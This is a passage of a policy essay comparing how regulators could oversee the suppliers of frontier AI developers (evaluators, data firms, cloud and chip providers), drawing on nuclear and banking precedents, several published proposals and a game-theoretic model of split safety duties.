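### Ordinary parts and the cost of nuclear rules

Strict rules can drive suppliers away. A company that makes 1% of its sales to nuclear plants may decide that the business isn't worth the paperwork and inspections. The NRC has heard complaints that nuclear quality programmes are hard to introduce for small and advanced reactors, and that this affects their supply chains. The concern is reasonable, though the complaints don't show how many firms have left the market.

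Part 21 exempts suppliers of "commercial grade" items, meaning parts that they did not design and make under a nuclear quality programme. Suppose a plant needs a pressure switch that a manufacturer also sells to food factories. The plant can buy the ordinary switch and "dedicate" it, which means identifying the characteristics that matter for safety, such as the pressure at which the switch operates, and verifying them through inspections, tests or analysis. The plant can also hire another firm to do this. Whoever dedicates the switch must then evaluate and report defects, while the manufacturer can keep selling switches without dealing with the NRC.

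Part 21 also helps small firms that do sell basic components. The NRC points out that when these firms can't evaluate a problem themselves, they can reduce their costs by passing the evaluation to their customers.

Dedication moves much of the work of checking parts to the buyer, who may not do it well. By December 2024 the NRC had completed 30 inspections of dedication at plants. Most of the findings were minor, and seven were low-level violations. One common problem was that plants had not turned all the design requirements into characteristics to check.

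The exemption also doesn't cover parts that must be checked during manufacture because the buyer cannot verify their quality after delivery. NRC inspectors noted, for example, that excess carbon in a large forging may occupy only a small area, so test samples can miss it.

A similar exemption for AI would suit free software such as LiteLLM. Its authors would have no reporting duty, but a developer that used it in a system holding model weights would have to test it and report serious defects. A cloud provider's management network is more like a forging, because the customer can't fully inspect it. Training data falls in between.

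The NRC may soon relax its own approach. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal for a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, which would match quality requirements to the risk from each part and let the NRC drop supplier oversight "where appropriate". The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The magazine does not list Part 21 among the affected regulations, so suppliers of basic components would probably still have to report defects.

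## Which form of authority fits which supplier, and who should hold it

American nuclear suppliers have a narrow duty to report defects to their regulator, and American banks' technology suppliers can expect visits from examiners. Most suppliers to frontier AI developers have no such specific obligations to any regulator. The nine cases compare as follows.

| Supplier | Form of authority | Regulator | Trigger | Sanction | Result so far |
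|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any supplier, under frontier AI laws | None over the supplier; duties on the developer | European Commission; three US states | An incident, or a request to the developer | Fines on the developer | First EU requests for information in August 2026 |
| Evaluators, such as Irregular | General enforcement power; California register of auditors from 2029 | FTC; California's Government Operations Agency | Suspected breach or complaint | Orders; removal from the register | Irregular chose whom to tell about its faulty tests |
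| Training-data suppliers, such as Mercor | General enforcement power; export licensing for some buyers | FTC; BIS | Suspected breach; sale to a restricted buyer | Orders; civil penalties | No public action over Mercor's breach |
| Cloud providers, under know-your-customer proposals | Direct duty to check and report customers | US Commerce Department | A foreign customer or a very large training run | Penalties; orders to end service | No general rule yet |
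| Chip companies and foreign data centres | Licensing | BIS | Sale or rental to companies from certain countries | Up to twice the transaction's value; prison; export ban | Approval for a quarter of the chips requested for China; few delivered |
| Cloud providers and data centres in Europe | Direct duty, with inspection | National authorities; two UK regulators under the Bill | Size and line of business | Under NIS2, maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Some national laws late; UK Bill not in force |
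| US banks' technology suppliers | Inspection without designation | Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC | Certain work for a bank | Orders | 173 examinations in four years; effect on failures unknown |
| Critical suppliers to European and British finance | Designation | Three EU agencies; three UK regulators | Many financial firms' dependence on the supplier | EU penalties for withholding information; UK orders | 19 EU and 9 UK designations; serious outages since |
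| Nuclear component suppliers | Direct duty to report defects; contract terms that the regulator checks | NRC | Knowledge of a dangerous defect | Personal penalties for officers | One forge's parts located at 17 reactors, after decades of irregular records |

These powers have mostly helped regulators learn things from suppliers that no single customer could have told them. Nobody has measured how many failures any of the powers prevented.

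### What separates the cases

The right form of authority depends largely on whether several developers share the supplier. If a labelling firm works only for Meta, Meta bears most of the damage when the firm fails, and a duty on Meta may be enough. Irregular's faulty setup affected four developers, each of which could see only its own tests. When a supplier is shared, someone therefore needs to be able to identify all its customers, through a register like the EU's or a list of purchasers like the one nuclear suppliers keep.

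The right form of authority also depends on whether the supplier knows things its customers don't, as Fellside Compute does when an intrusion appears only in its own logs. A contract is weak protection in that case. Under a direct duty to report, a supplier that stays silent commits an offence against the regulator, and the duty needs few inspectors. But only inspection has much chance of finding problems that the supplier has missed or is determined to hide.

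Finally, some suppliers are much easier to replace than others. Meta could pause its work with Mercor, so Mercor has a reason to listen to Meta. But a developer can't credibly threaten to leave the company that runs most of its machines. A regulator that could only order the developer to leave couldn't credibly threaten to do so either. Such a supplier needs a regulator that can order it to make repairs.

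A large compute provider meets all three conditions, so it is the best candidate for supervision with binding orders. An evaluator usually has several customers and knows things they don't, but they can replace it fairly easily, so a duty to report escapes and name the affected customers would probably be enough. A similar duty would probably be enough for a data supplier's security breaches. With a free software library, the duty has to fall on whoever builds it into a sensitive system.

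Chip exports don't fit this scheme, which depends on the customer wanting the supplier to behave well. When a Chinese laboratory orders chips it can't legally have, buyer and seller both want the sale to go through, so no contract between them will protect anyone else. Licensing, supported by customer checks, is the natural tool here.

These conditions also change over time. Anthropic depended less on any one provider after it added two more in 2026. A law that named cloud companies as irreplaceable would become outdated, whereas a regulator can review a designation every few years.

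### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, and they count five to ten of these in the United States. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, regardless of how it trained any particular model.

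They mainly criticize the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The threshold is also awkward to apply. For instance, training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts.

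This approach would help somewhat with suppliers. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at everything a developer does, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. An examiner with that remit could easily ask who runs the data centres. A cloud provider could also help check a developer's annual spending more easily than the size of one training run, because its invoices already add up that spending.

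But Fellside's logs would still be out of reach. A defender could reply that a regulator should learn to supervise ten developers properly before it takes on hundreds of suppliers, especially given the government's shortage of technical experts, which Ball and Ramakrishnan stress. That is a good reason to start with developers, but a less convincing reason never to add suppliers, given the comparison they draw with financial services, where regulation of whole companies is common. American bank regulators supervise the whole bank and can still examine its suppliers.

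### Reaching the supplier through the contract

Reed and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI companies as suppliers to firms such as banks, compare two ways of reaching a supplier.

One form of authority works through the customer's contract with the supplier. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource work to make sure the supplier tells them about anything that could seriously affect the service. The supplier must also cooperate with the regulator and give it, the firm and the firm's auditors access to the relevant data and premises. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers.

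A frontier AI law could copy this by forbidding developers to rent from Fellside unless the contract let the regulator in. This would be much stronger than an ordinary flow-down clause, because the regulator could inspect for itself. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist such terms where they can't predict what an autonomous system will do. A compute provider has weaker grounds for resisting, since it knows its own building. It might still refuse one developer, but if every frontier developer had to demand the same clause, it would lose all of them as customers by refusing.

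The other way is to extend the regulator's authority to the supplier itself, as the UK does with critical suppliers to finance. Reed and colleagues see several difficulties. A foreign supplier's government may object. If every country applies its own rules to the same supplier, those rules will overlap and sometimes conflict. The regulator may also lack the expertise to understand what it receives.

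Their answer to the first difficulty is to cooperate with the supplier's home regulator, which should work if the home country has similar rules. If it doesn't, the contract route looks better. A developer in London can promise its own regulator access to a data centre in Malaysia as a condition of doing business there, without anyone having to claim authority over Malaysia.

### Letting suppliers set the conditions

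Suppliers could also help police developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent supervisor inside each frontier laboratory with the power to halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. Laboratories would at first accept the supervisor by contract. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make supervision a condition of "money, cover, and compute", so Fellside might refuse to rent chips to a developer that rejected the supervisor.

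Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent in banking. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through a shared clearing house. It inspected any member that was the subject of rumours, published the results, and could expel a bank that did badly.

Fellside seems unlikely to do the same to its largest customer. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A provider with a share of that business would be tempted to accept almost any supervision as adequate, and some providers also own part of the developer. The paper discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

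The paper concedes that contracts will bind only willing companies, and that lasting oversight needs laws on licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Contracts would build expertise while legislators write those laws. This seems right for insurers, who lose money when a customer takes bad risks, but more doubtful for cloud providers, who mostly make money when the customer grows.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments bar developers from gathering enough advanced chips for a frontier training run unless they submit to oversight. Chip companies and data centres would help enforce this rule but would have no power to waive it.

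Auditors would also receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one proposed method, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms broke that link. OpenAI released o1 the same month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as evidence that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A government could still avoid some of this problem by making access to chips depend on a developer's total spending.

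### Treating the cloud as a utility

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator is more concerned with the market power of the cloud companies. It says Amazon, Microsoft, and Google hold two-thirds of a $600 billion market, and proposes six measures of the kind governments have used on utilities. Each company would have to keep its cloud business separate from its other businesses, treat cloud customers neutrally, and let them move their data. Lawmakers would also designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, restrict ownership by foreign adversaries, and require know-your-customer checks.

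Rules on moving data could make a provider easier to replace and so reduce the need to supervise it. But Vanderbilt's example is a small software developer put off by the fee for taking its data elsewhere. Rules about fees won't help a frontier developer find the hundreds of thousands of available chips it needs to switch providers.

Separating cloud businesses from AI developers would do more for AI oversight, though Vanderbilt proposes it for other reasons. If Google's cloud business had to be independent of Google DeepMind, it would become an outside supplier, and a regulator could compare its records with what DeepMind reported. This would address the problem of in-house computing, which almost no other proposal handles well.

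Breaking up some of the world's largest companies is an extreme way to get better records, and it could slow work that benefits from designing chips, data centres and models together. Vanderbilt would presumably answer that the main gains are in competition and national security. A legislature that isn't persuaded of those gains would do better to extend reporting duties to in-house computing.

### What a duty on one company does to another

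LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech thinks it is a mistake to look for a single such actor. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he imagines a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and asks nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants had to inspect the food anyway.

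*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this mathematically. In the paper, the supplier is an AI developer that builds a general-purpose model, which a second company adapts for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer moves first and raises it from 0 to *b*₀. The adapter then raises it to *b*₁. Each extra bit of safety costs more than the last, and customers pay more for a safer product. If the companies split the revenue equally, and the other quantities in the model equal 1, their profits are

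developer: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

adapter: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is therefore 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to bring the product to a safety level of 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it profitable for the developer to invest nothing. The adapter must then supply the whole 0.4 to stay in the market, and it still makes a small profit by doing so. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. Without the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the adapter would have stopped at 0.25.

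| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the adapter alone makes the product less safe. In the original paper, the companies also bargain over the split before they invest, and in its example a requirement of 0.49 leaves safety at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement will backfire for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, as long as costs have this general shape. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same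 effect.

A strict rule on the adapter alone raises safety but eliminates the adapter's profit. Requirements on both companies double the safety level and leave both better off than with no rule. The companies couldn't have achieved this through promises to each other, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, leaving the developer with less than it earned before the agreement.

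When a frontier developer buys data or computing power, it is in the adapter's position and its supplier moves first. A weak duty on the developer alone could encourage a data supplier to check its work less carefully, since the developer has to test the data anyway. Enforceable contract terms would weaken this effect, because the developer could insist that the supplier meet a minimum standard.

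Two of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to frontier AI. The first is that the second company can always make up for what the first left undone, whereas a developer can't repair Fellside's management network however much it spends. The other is that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment. Laufer himself says the model doesn't measure any existing law, so it isn't evidence that the present laws have backfired, though it is a good reason to ask how suppliers will respond to a duty on developers.

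### One hundred audits or twenty examinations

Contract-based supervision can duplicate a lot of work. If five developers use the same twenty suppliers and each audits all of them, they carry out 100 audits. A regulator could examine each supplier once and share the results, which takes 20 examinations. But if each developer has four suppliers of its own, the developers need only 20 audits in total, and a regulator would not reduce that number.

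This overstates the saving, because some checks concern only one customer. An examination of Amazon, for example, would not normally have covered Capital One's firewall. Suppose a full audit takes ten weeks of staff time, eight on the supplier's general systems and two on its work for the customer doing the audit. The regulator can take over the eight weeks of general checks, but each developer still has to do the other two weeks itself.

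| Developers served by each supplier | Contract audits | Direct examinations | Staff-weeks, contracts only | Staff-weeks, with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 240 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

Developers could get most of the saving without a regulator by pooling their audits, as nuclear plant operators do. Competitors would have to trust one another with information about their suppliers, and someone would have to pay for the work. The saving from direct examination would also disappear if five governments each insisted on their own examination, because the total would be back at 100.

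Duplicate audits have some value. If each of five developers had an independent 20% chance of noticing a fault, there would be about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one would notice it. A single examiner would have to be much better than any of the developers to match that. But in practice the chances are rarely independent, because auditors tend to look in the same places. For months, none of Irregular's four customers noticed that its tests could reach the internet.

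### An existing agency or a new one

The first argument for a new regulator is that the existing candidates have other legal purposes. BIS can act on exports, bank regulators on services to banks, and Ofcom, under the UK Bill, on the security and continuity of data centres. None of them has the job of preventing harm from frontier models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) add in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that many of the tools policymakers use on AI were developed in response to single-task systems and still carry assumptions from that time. Amending an old statute is usually simpler than founding an agency, but staff who have spent their careers on telephone networks or loans may treat AI as secondary.

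Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the debate focuses too much on the content of rules, when law must also create the institutions that produce and apply them. One of her examples is a registration regime for frontier models. A registrar could ask each developer to list its main suppliers, a task that no American agency clearly has.

On expertise alone, the best regulator depends on the supplier. Bank examiners already know how to inspect a data centre, and a new agency would take years to match them. No agency has comparable experience with test environments or training data. Reed and colleagues suspect that the people with the necessary knowledge of AI mainly work for the large AI companies, and suggest that regulation might require those companies to do the analysis themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as a reason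 to be wary of this, since its regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people.

Existing agencies can usually act faster than new ones. The FTC could send subpoenas about the 2026 incidents without waiting for a new law, while California's register of auditors won't open until 2029. But a new body can also become useful quickly if it starts inside an established institution. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which sits within the European Commission, and contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such incidents.

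Relying on existing agencies leaves some suppliers with several regulators and others with none. A data centre near London could answer to two regulators under the UK Bill, and to financial regulators as well if it served banks, while an evaluator might answer to none. A new AI regulator would cover the evaluator, but it would also add another regulator for the data centre unless it took over some of the existing agencies' powers.

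Foreign suppliers are a problem for both. BIS can reach a data centre in Malaysia because the chips are subject to American export law, and the EU can tell financial firms to stop using a designated supplier that doesn't set up a European subsidiary. A new AI regulator would start without such leverage. To inspect a company like Irregular, which is Israeli, it would probably have to require developers to hire only evaluators that agree to inspection.

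Capture by industry is the most serious worry about a specialised regulator. Such a regulator would oversee a handful of very rich companies, hire many of its staff from them, and depend on them for information. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, a cooling-off period before staff can move to a laboratory, and a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays its own supervisor. They admit that these rules would reduce the dependence and make it easier to see, but would not remove it.

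An old agency can be open to industry influence too. The Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions for chip sales to China with Nvidia, which asked Chinese buyers to comment on them. A regulator may also fail to use its strong powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

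Hadfield also discusses regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that a government licenses and supervises. This could attract experts whom a government can't afford. But companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient supervisor, and Irregular's slow disclosure suggests how a firm behaves when it depends on its customers for income. The government could withdraw the licences of lax supervisors, but it would need enough expertise of its own to recognise them.

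### A lead body that calls on other agencies

Governments could also combine the two approaches. A small AI body would keep the register of developers' suppliers, decide which ones mattered, and ask an existing agency to examine them. For example, Ofcom might inspect Fellside's London data centre and answer the AI body's questions about who could copy a model's weights. The AI body would then compare Ofcom's answers with what the developers had said.

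Parts of this already exist. American bank regulators choose one agency to lead each examination of a shared supplier. Reed and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives financial regulators supervisory powers over AI in their own sector because they know it best. Four British regulators have set up a forum to coordinate their work on digital services.

The arrangement would save money and keep experienced inspectors in charge of buildings and networks, but it could also let everyone avoid responsibility. If a model were stolen from Fellside, Ofcom could say that it had answered the questions it was asked, and the AI body could say that it had no power to inspect. An agency that received a request with no deadline might also put it off for months while it dealt with its own priorities.

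The law could deal with this by making the AI body responsible for the result and letting it send its own inspectors if the other agency didn't act within, say, 30 days. It would also need to let the agencies share confidential information, which export law, for example, generally restricts. In the United States the AI body would have to do more of the work itself, because neither BIS nor the bank examiners have general authority over data centres. For evaluators and most training-data suppliers, no other agency has the right powers.
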